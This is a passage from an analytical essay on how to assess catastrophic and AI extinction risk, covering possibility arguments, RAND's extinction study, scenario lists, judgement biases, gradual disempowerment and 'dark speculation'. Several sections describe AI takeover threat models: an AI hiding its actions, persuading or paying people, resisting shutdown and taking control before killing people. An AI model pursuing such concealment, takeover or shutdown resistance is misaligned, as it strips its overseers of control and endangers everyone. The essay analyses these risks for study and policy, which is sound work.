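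A metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 therefore looks much less likely than it did, but the evidence has not excluded it. Sun and Gudmundsson, in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, note that only a few modelling studies have explored the mechanism. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration still calls the loss of polar ice a significant threat, and Thwaites Glacier alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by 0.65 metres. The IPCC's latest full assessment gives a likely total sea-level rise of 44 to 76 centimetres by 2100 under medium emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels*, the assessment does not rule out a larger rise, because of "deep uncertainty linked to ice sheet processes".

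Neither of Betz's rules reflects these changes. A metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica was possible under the permissive rule before 2016 and still is, because nobody has refuted it. It has never qualified as possible under the strict rule, because nobody has shown that it is consistent with everything scientists know. Yet the scientists involved clearly thought they were learning something about whether it could happen.

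### Katzav's alternative

Katzav uses the dispute to argue that both rules misdescribe what scientists mean by "possible". If the word meant only "not known to be false", DeConto and Pollard would have had nothing to prove, since everyone already agreed that nobody had ruled out a metre. Clerc and colleagues' objection would also have been irrelevant, because it weakened the argument that the outcome could happen without refuting the claim.

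The strict rule is too demanding. Every climate model contains simplifications that scientists know to be false, so a model's results can't prove that an outcome is consistent with everything they know. Betz accepts this and doubts whether even the best climate models can establish what is possible. Katzav thinks it shows that the rule is wrong. Scientists don't yet have the computing power to work out everything that their knowledge of ice, ocean and air implies, but they still draw conclusions about what is possible.

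By his own definition, an outcome is possible if nobody knows that it is false and if it fits what people know, at least roughly, about "the basic way things are" in the area concerned. This includes present circumstances and the laws or mechanisms that govern how they change. To show that an outcome is possible, a scientist therefore has to show how something like the real mechanisms could produce it.

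A little evidence is not enough to meet this standard. In 1980 Imbrie and Imbrie used a model with only two equations to project the Earth's ice ages and found that, without human influence, a long cooling trend would continue for another 23,000 years. In 1993 Saltzman and colleagues used a model with four variables to show how carbon dioxide might end the cycle of ice ages. Both groups presented their results as consequences or illustrations of a model and did not claim to have shown how the real climate might behave. Scientists drew conclusions about the real climate later, from models that represented the atmosphere, oceans and ice sheets and how they affect one another.

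Katzav's standard explains why the ice-cliff argument took the form it did, but it does not show which side was right, because it does not specify how good approximate knowledge has to be. DeConto and Pollard seem to have demanded less than their critics. The philosopher Corey Dethier objects more broadly in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* that the case for talking about possibilities instead of probabilities is weak and conflicts with successful scientific practice. He thinks scientists should interpret at least some model results as probabilities.

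Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, replies that scientists often can't tell how far a model's past successes support its uncertain predictions. Around 2010, for instance, climate models simulated the collapse of a major Atlantic current this century only if scientists added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that caused past collapses. The error clearly mattered, but nobody could say how much it distorted the forecasts, so a probability calculated from those models would have looked more reliable than it was.

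An AI extinction scenario may meet Katzav's standard at some steps but not at others. Scientists have approximate knowledge of how diseases spread and how gases warm the planet, so they can check the physical steps. They know much less about what goals a future AI system would have or what it could persuade people to do. A scenario with an unproven step is an unverified possibility in Betz's sense, even if its physical steps are well supported.

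### Two tests for "it could happen"

Sometimes people can't get beyond the claim that a technology *can* lead to something terrible. Hansson's "mere possibility arguments" have this form:

*A* can lead to *B*.
*B* should not happen.
Therefore nobody should do *A*.

The argument also has a positive version, in which *B* is good and people should therefore do *A*. Since anyone can invent an unlimited number of such arguments, Hansson offers two tests for deciding which deserve attention.

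The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action. For example, someone might argue against nanotechnology because it could produce brain implants that control people's behaviour. But it could also produce implants that let disabled people move again. If the good result is at least as plausible and important as the bad one, the original argument fails. If the two are equally important, together they give no reason to favour or oppose nanotechnology.

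The test of alternative causes is whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people who had access to nanotechnology and people who did not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever researchers would develop if they gave up nanotechnology. The test also applies to hopeful claims. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until somebody outlines a solution, this hope is not a reason to prefer either technology.

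The tests don't always settle an argument. Hansson considers, for example, the fear that armies will attack with flying robots the size of insects. The same robots could gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. A critic could then say that terrorists might use them too, and a defender could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute unresolved, but by this stage both sides have had to state assumptions they could otherwise have left vague. The tests also make people look for possibilities beyond those already mentioned or those that suit their opinions.

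Betz regards arguments of this kind as weak and preliminary, because a fuller comparison of everything each option might lead to would replace them. Hansson himself made the tests only one part of a longer procedure, which he published in 2011:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
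3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, by asking whether the danger is new, whether its effects have no limit in space or time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from the different futures it might lead to, and look for a course of action that would be defensible in all of them.

### Testing the argument against advanced AI

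The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so nobody should build it, has exactly the form that Hansson describes.

AI might also prevent extinction, for example by helping scientists find a treatment during a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Preventing extinction matters as much as not causing it, so the argument fails the test of alternative effects if AI could as plausibly prevent extinction as cause it. More ordinary benefits, such as curing common diseases, would defeat the argument only for someone who thinks they matter at least as much as human survival.

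A defender of this argument can answer that AI is more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Natural disasters threaten humanity so rarely that protection from them is worth little over the next century. Human-made dangers such as engineered diseases may be much greater, but AI could help people create them as well as guard against them. This answer may well be right, but it needs evidence about how plausible each effect is, so the argument no longer rests on mere possibility. The defender can also argue only for postponing advanced AI, since that would keep most of its benefits available for later, while extinction could not be reversed.

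The vague claim that extinction could follow from AI fails the test of alternative causes, because humanity might die out in a nuclear war or a pandemic whether or not anyone builds AI. But people can lose control to an AI system only if that system exists, so an argument about loss of control is specific to AI in a way that the "nano divide" was not specific to nanotechnology.

The result also depends on who is deciding. The argument gives one company only a weak reason to stop if its competitors carry on, because people could lose control of a competitor's system instead. It is a much stronger argument for all developers to stop together, which would leave no competitor's system to lose control of.

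The narrower claim that survives both tests is that advanced AI may open a path to extinction that would not otherwise exist, and that nobody has shown its protective effects are large enough to offset this danger. The danger would be new, have no obvious limit in space or time, and affect complex systems everywhere, so it ranks high on the criteria in Hansson's fourth step and deserves the scientific evaluation he calls for in the second. This does not establish that nobody should ever build advanced AI.

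### RAND's attempt

In May 2025 the American policy research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, which is probably the fullest evaluation of this kind. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

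This was a sensible design, because one good scenario could refute the hypothesis. It also set a high standard. The team counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation, and the word "conclusively" ruled out scenarios that only might work. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

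The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war under existing constraints. The world has about 12,000 warheads, which is too few to reach everyone with explosions or to contaminate all the usable farmland with radiation. Even if the targets were the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Billions might die, but the team thought some people would most likely survive. If the stockpile were much larger, this would have to be recalculated.

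Diseases were harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. To leave only 5,000 of eight billion people, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of them. Some communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to find another way to reach them. The team still considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. According to the passages from their report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they could not determine whether it was likely, but they could not rule it out.

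Their third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce every year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

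The gas scenario therefore only partly meets Katzav's standard. Physics explains how such gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but the study does not show how an AI system would get them made in such quantities while governments were watching.

The team used the three routes to identify four things an AI system would need. It would need the goal of causing extinction. It would need control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would need to hide what it was doing for long enough and persuade people to help. And it would need to keep running without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had broken down. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing.

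Present systems do not appear to have all four abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. But Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

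The team concluded that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, though not completely impossible. They noted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He prefers measures that would help whatever the source of the danger, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics.

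### Routes that nobody has named

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that an advanced AI system would not be limited to RAND's three routes. The group argued that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

Its other objection is that an AI system might take control first and kill people later, if at all. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in 8,000. The Netherlands then surrendered. An AI system might also win people over with propaganda or pay them. Once in control, it would have no need to hurry and could use any method to kill people.

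The example shows that an attacker can take over a country without killing most of its people, but not that an AI system could do the same. Germany had an army in the Netherlands and could send officials and police to run the country, whereas an AI system would need people or machines to do that work. The Dutch also regained control after five years, because other countries were still fighting Germany. To be permanent, a takeover by AI would have to be worldwide, or at least leave nobody able to reverse it.

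The objection still weakens one of the RAND team's conclusions. They reasoned that nobody could produce enough of the gases by accident, because the production would have to be hidden from human observers. If people had already lost control, an AI system would not need to hide anything. It might then make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, much as people have unintentionally driven other species extinct. The system would still need physical resources and the ability to run without human help, but it might not need extinction as a goal.

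Defenders of the study can answer that critics who believe in another route should name one. They can argue that an AI system, however intelligent, has a limited set of tools for killing everyone, and that "it will think of something" is a mere possibility argument, which would apply equally to any opponent said to be clever enough. The demand is fair for the lower bound, because an unnamed route can't raise it when nobody can check whether the route would work.

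RAND's list may still be incomplete, even though no one has named a route that it leaves out. Anyone who found a workable way to kill everyone would have good reason not to publish it, so people have probably thought of more routes than appear in the public debate. The main reason to doubt the list, though, is that three people chose it in advance from dangers that were already familiar.

### What a failed search shows

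Refuting a hundred routes to catastrophe would not show that catastrophe is impossible, because a route that nobody has described might still work. Betz calls the mistake of inferring impossibility from such refutations the "ignoring surprise" fallacy.

He illustrates it with the Large Hadron Collider. One argument for the collider's safety was that no consistent physical theory allowed microscopic black holes to be stable and swallow matter. He objects that perhaps nobody had yet thought of the right theory. This is a correct criticism of that argument, but it doesn't apply to Giddings and Mangano's white-dwarf argument, which assumed stable black holes from the start.

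A failed search can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on the chance that the search would have found a workable route if there was one. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a workable route exists, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a route exists becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 50% and the search had a 90% chance of finding a route if one existed, failing to find one reduces the probability to about 9%. If the search had a 20% chance, failure reduces the probability only to about 44%.

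For AI, neither number is easy to obtain. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between 10% and 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. These figures estimate whether a catastrophe will happen, not whether a route to one exists, but they show how little agreement there is to start from. As for *d*, people may be quite good at finding plans that people could invent and much worse at finding plans that only a more capable system would think of. The RAND team's failure to find a conclusive scenario is therefore better evidence about attacks by humans using AI than about the actions of a much more intelligent system.

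A refutation of a particular route to catastrophe is stronger when it rests on a physical quantity. If the existing warheads can't kill everyone, a more intelligent attacker can't kill everyone with them either, provided that the calculation is right and no other weapon kills the survivors. By contrast, some arguments say that an AI system would fail because it needs human engineers to maintain its electricity supply, and these hold only until machines can do the engineers' work.

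## Why lists of scenarios are incomplete

Most risk assessments don't try to exclude a whole range of outcomes. Analysts list the things that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each would be, and hope that nothing important is missing. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this practice its standard form. They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario therefore has a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triples:

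*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. If analysts sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst, they get a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick interpret the far end of this curve as the "maximum possible damage". But when the curve comes from a list, its far end is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the list may omit a worse scenario.

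People also leave scenarios off a list because they are unaware of them. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to AI. It finds that published AI scenarios tend to cover one field each, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't follow the whole chain from the source of the danger to the harm. Nobody knows how much a fuller set would add. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that there are no objective criteria for judging whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where researchers have long catalogued attackers' methods.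 An incomplete set will understate the total risk, unless analysts have overestimated the risks they did include.

### A number for everything else

Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study argued that any list of nuclear accidents is finite while the number of possible accidents is infinite, so no amount of careful work on the listed accidents could reassure them about the others.

Kaplan and Garrick agreed with the critics that lists of scenarios are incomplete, but they did not see this as a reason to stop building reactors. They argued that an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. This argument works only if the unlisted dangers are about equally large for both options. That is doubtful when one option is new and the other is familiar, because long use tends to reveal hidden dangers.

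Kaplan and Garrick also proposed a fix, which is to add one more entry, *s*ₙ₊₁, called "other", that contains every scenario not on the list. This residual category makes the list logically complete. They admitted that it looks like a trick, but they thought it replaced an emotional question with one that people could answer from evidence, namely what probability "other" should have. Analysts always know that no scenario in this category has happened yet, because they would have added it to the list if it had. They can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate how often an unlisted accident will occur from the years of operation without one.

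That gives the residual category a probability but not a measure of damage, and Kaplan and Garrick offer no method for finding one. A long record without unlisted accidents suggests that they are rare, but the damage from one could still be any size. Suppose the evidence puts the frequency of "other" at one in a thousand per year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year if the damage would be $1 million, and $100 million a year if it would be $100 billion. The largest loss in the set is also unknown, because the damage from "other" is unknown.

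The probability assigned to "other" also doesn't help engineers prevent the accident. They can replace a valve if they learn that it may stick, but knowing that "other" has a probability of 0.1% only lets them add general protection, such as a thicker wall or a larger evacuation zone, and hope that it suits whatever happens.

### The car that would not start

People often choose the number for "other" by judgement, and experiments suggest that they choose badly. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the best-known study. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The one in this study showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked students to estimate how many of 100 delays caused by a car not starting each branch would account for.

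One group of students saw the whole tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. If the students in those two groups had allowed for what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems". The same researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for both the students and the mechanics.

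| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. In the tree without those three branches, only 6.2 of the 39 percentage points, or about 16%, went to "all other problems". The rest went to the remaining branches, including the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43%. In the other shortened tree, about 28% of the missing share went to "all other problems".

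Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures show a somewhat larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Experience seems to have helped, though the groups were small (13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one), and even the mechanics misplaced more than half of the missing share. The correct answers came from other people's estimates rather than records of real breakdowns, so the experiment measures inconsistency between groups, not error about cars.

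In a second study with the same result, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list may therefore make the whole danger look smaller and its listed parts look too important. People also gave the same set of faults more importance when the experimenters split it from one branch into two.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations for why the missing share does not move. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but put them under a remaining branch (ambiguity), as when someone counts a faulty ignition cable as an electrical problem and assigns it to the battery. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The experiment found that availability broadly threatens estimates of this kind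 and that ambiguity adds to the problem in some cases. Ambiguity is easier to fix because clearer labels would help, but they would not help people think of causes that have never occurred to them.

### Why a described danger seems likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation, which they called support theory. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), they argue that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. If *H* is one hypothesis and *A* is the alternative, the judged probability of *H* is

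*s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*))

where *s* stands for support. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description usually has more support because it reminds people of particular cases. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

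Under this theory, people always judge the residual category "other" to be less probable than they would if the dangers in it were described. Suppose the named dangers have a total support of 60 and "other" has 20. The judged probability of "other" is then 20/80, or 25%. If "other" is replaced with three described dangers, each with a support of 15, their combined probability becomes 45/105, or about 43%, even if the three cover exactly the same events. Dangers that nobody has thought of can't be described, so their judged probability never increases in this way.

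Analysts can't correct for this by multiplying "other" by a standard factor. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some sums above 100% and some below in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for this. The errors therefore vary in direction as well as size, at least when people judge only two possibilities. Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking had a smaller effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for frequencies doesn't eliminate the problem, which also appeared in the fault-tree study, where people were asked how many delays in 100 each branch would cause.

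Added detail can even lead people to break a basic rule of probability. Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, because each happens whenever both do. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

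How often people make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, depends heavily on how the question is worded. In another experiment, 65% of people gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. When people were asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake.

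The forecasters may also have learned something from the longer description. Reading about an invasion of Poland gave anyone who had not considered it good reason to raise their estimate of a diplomatic break. The mistake is to judge the longer story more likely than the shorter one it contains. A writer who adds detail to an AI scenario may likewise show readers a real danger, but each new detail makes that exact story less likely while making it more convincing.

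### Kahn, Wack and scenario planning

Scenario planners have long said that their stories are not predictions. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, wrote about how a nuclear war might start, escalate and end. He believed officials avoided the subject because it was horrifying, and that a concrete sequence of events would make them face decisions they might one day have to take.

Pierre Wack developed a business version of scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. He wrote in 1985 that his first scenarios were little use because they combined uncertainties managers already knew about and didn't help them decide anything. He then tried to separate what was still uncertain from what was more or less bound to happen. For example, some oil-exporting countries were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing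 production to meet demand. Scenarios that started from such facts included a sharp rise in the oil price, which Shell's managers had discussed before the oil crisis of October 1973.

Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, so that they would recognise a break with the past sooner. He didn't claim to have predicted the crisis. The story made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works. It comes from Wack, who ran the exercise, and it doesn't show how many other companies wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

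Experiments have had mixed results. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, found in the early 1990s that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people choose bounds they are 98% sure contain the true value, it falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. Experts make the same mistake. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

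Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they imagined more ways each outcome could come about, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts who were most open to different points of view, and who normally made better forecasts, were the most affected.

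Scenario exercises therefore seem better for widening the range of outcomes people consider than for estimating probabilities, and Kahn and Wack described their purpose in roughly this way. But they direct attention to the outcomes their writers chose to include.

### Who chooses the scenarios

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to prepare for emergencies. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 12 of the 15 involved terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

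Officials then used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, so the choice of scenarios affected their conclusions. If a planner counts the scenarios in which a capability would be useful, one that helps only against terrorism can score as high as 12, while one that helps only in natural disasters can score no more than three. The set could therefore give a distorted picture of what the country should prepare for, even if all 15 scenarios were realistic.

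Recent and dramatic events are the easiest to remember, and people tend to judge an event as likely if examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers in the 1970s. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers carried more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Readers' estimates of deaths from each cause closely matched the coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues caution that readers may also influence the papers, since editors may print what their readers already think is important.

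In the early 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, observed the Lucretius problem among people living on flood plains. He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about, and that people had great difficulty imagining a flood that had never occurred.

One remedy is for planners to choose scenarios by a rule they state in advance. Mengesha and colleagues aimed for variety instead of choosing the most likely AI scenarios. They used four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they made three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The resulting scenarios include types that a planner might not have considered otherwise.

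This makes the selection easier to criticise, because anyone can see which distinctions the planners used, but it can't protect against a distinction that nobody thought of. If a fourth one mattered and all eight scenarios fell on the same side of it, the list would omit half of the 16 combinations and still look complete. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding bias altogether may be impossible. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger and tangible harm, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where a government could step in. That is sensible for planning an emergency response, but it favours sudden events.

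### Harm that builds up slowly

Many serious harms have no clear beginning. Slovic and colleagues list several ways in which experts overlook routes to disaster, and one is that they are slow to notice effects that accumulate. People had long recognised that burning coal meant accidents to miners, but they took much longer to discover that it also caused acid rain, which damaged lakes and forests. Another is that experts fail to foresee how people will react to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so more people build on the land behind them, and the average yearly loss can end up higher than before.

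The main AI example is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any group seizing power.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to treat people reasonably well, even when their leaders aren't especially kind. It also lets people resist by striking, refusing to serve or taking their money elsewhere. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions that use them will outcompete those that don't. Each replacement may look like an improvement, but institutions would depend on people less and less and gradually lose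 their reason to treat them well.

Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that tax those companies would depend less on taxing voters' incomes. If AI systems also wrote most of the news and entertainment, they would help shape what people thought about these changes. By the time most people objected, they might have no effective way to change course.

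Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Some of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. This suggests that a government won't necessarily mistreat people once it stops depending on their work, though Norway still needed Norwegians to run the country.

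Critics of the argument for gradual disempowerment can reply that people would notice the change, have years to respond, and still have votes and property. AI systems that followed people's instructions could also warn them and help them organise. This reply is strongest for democracies that act early. But a country or company that held back alone might lose out to its rivals, so people could see the problem clearly and still fail to stop it. The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in almost every important role, including political ones. If institutions still depended on people for even a few roles, people might keep much of their influence.

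Lists of sudden events tend to leave out gradual disempowerment, which belongs to the outcome class of permanent loss of control, though nobody has shown that it will happen. It has no date, attacker or single accident to which an analyst could attach a loss. An analyst could write it as one long scenario, but would struggle to give it a probability or say when it had begun. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, no government capability was indispensable for responding to one of the scenarios. They suggest that either their list of capabilities had a gap or the problem did not call for an emergency response.

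### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose making lists longer through a process they call "dark speculation". One team writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks, estimates how often each catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts again with a new story.

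The idea comes from the terrorism insurance exercise with the car bomb in Atlanta. That exercise mainly involves estimating the size of the losses, and dark speculation would add their frequency.

A catastrophe moves from the unimagined group to the imagined group when someone writes a story about it, and to the observed group if it happens. An analyst can estimate the frequency of observed catastrophes by dividing the number of events by the number of years. Imagined catastrophes have no such record, so underwriters have to use their own estimates.

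Let λ be the expected number of catastrophes of a certain kind per year and ξ the average loss when one happens. The expected loss per year is λξ. An analyst who does not speculate will miss some of this, but perhaps not all, because she may hear about the danger from colleagues or the news. Let π be the share of the imagined risk that she takes into account anyway. Compared with the estimate from dark speculation, hers is off by

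(π − 1)λξ

Suppose that a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a frequency of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average, and would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion a year. If π is 0.25, the analyst counts only $0.5 billion of this, and the formula gives

(0.25 − 1) × 0.01 × $200 billion = −$1.5 billion a year

The minus sign means that her estimate is too low. An insurer who relied on it would collect $1.5 billion a year too little to cover the expected losses. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the shortfalls add up. For example, a second kind with a frequency of 0.1 a year, an average loss of $5 billion and a π of 0.5 would add $0.25 billion a year, making the total $1.75 billion.

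The shortfall shrinks if ordinary analysts learn to notice more. In the first example, if π rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the shortfall would drop to $0.5 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect speculation to be most valuable early, when few other people are thinking about the danger.

### Stories and prices

The formula measures the analyst's error relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the catastrophe in the first example really happens once in a thousand years, so the true expected loss is $0.2 billion a year. The underwriters' estimate of $2 billion is then $1.8 billion too high. The analyst who ignores three quarters of it gets $0.5 billion, which is only $0.3 billion too high. Dark speculation improves on doing nothing only if the underwriters' estimates are reasonably good.

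Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could inflate estimates, which is one reason they want one group to write the stories and another, the underwriters, to estimate how often the events would happen. Underwriters who didn't invent a catastrophe can more easily say that its frequency is close to zero. This separation should help, especially if nobody rewards the underwriters for agreeing with the writers. But underwriters still read the story before they estimate its frequency, and the forecasters who overestimated the probability of an invasion of Poland had only read about it.

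The amount of detail is also a difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" stories that explain what caused each step and what could have prevented it. A vaguer story would not show where to intervene. In their nerve-agent scenario, for example, the attacker asks an AI system for toxic molecules that are cheap to make. A company that watched for such requests could alert the security services, who could check laboratories for the ingredients and warn the subway's operators.

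But no underwriter can give a useful frequency for an attack at one street corner at eleven on a particular Tuesday, because the probability of that exact event is practically zero. The underwriter has to estimate the frequency of a wider class of similar attacks, and someone must decide how wide. A class that covers any radioactive bomb in any American city has a much higher frequency than one limited to Atlanta. The classes also mustn't overlap, or the total will count some losses twice. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point about reactors, where an entry such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes.

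Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with the process. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* only reviews tests of how these systems estimate probabilities, not how they invent catastrophes. Language models produced coherent and plausible estimates of some cyber risks, but nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate. Other researchers found that models' estimates were biased towards situations common in their training data. If the same bias affects the scenarios they write, models will tend to produce more of the familiar ones. Asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI is also circular, particularly if a system could recognise that people were using its answers to decide whether to restrict it.

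### What speculation leaves out

Dark speculation reduces the number of unimagined catastrophes but doesn't reveal how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues don't try to estimate that number. They warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate it, whereas someone who has never speculated might at least assume it is large.

The model also assumes that the expected loss from a catastrophe is finite, but this is false for some distributions of extreme losses. Human extinction raises a further problem, because an insurer would have to put a price on an event that kills all its customers.

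Nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. Carpenter and colleagues model this uncertainty by adding a random error to each loss estimate. They assume the errors average zero, which makes the estimates less precise but not too high or too low overall. That assumption is generous, because underwriters who read the same reports and use the same methods could all be wrong in the same direction, and asking more of them would then not help.

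The model also excludes slow change by design. It divides losses into a gradual part and sudden jumps, and speculation covers only the jumps, so it would miss gradual disempowerment however many rounds of stories people wrote. The basic model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although real attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new method. Carpenter and colleagues think later versions could allow for this.

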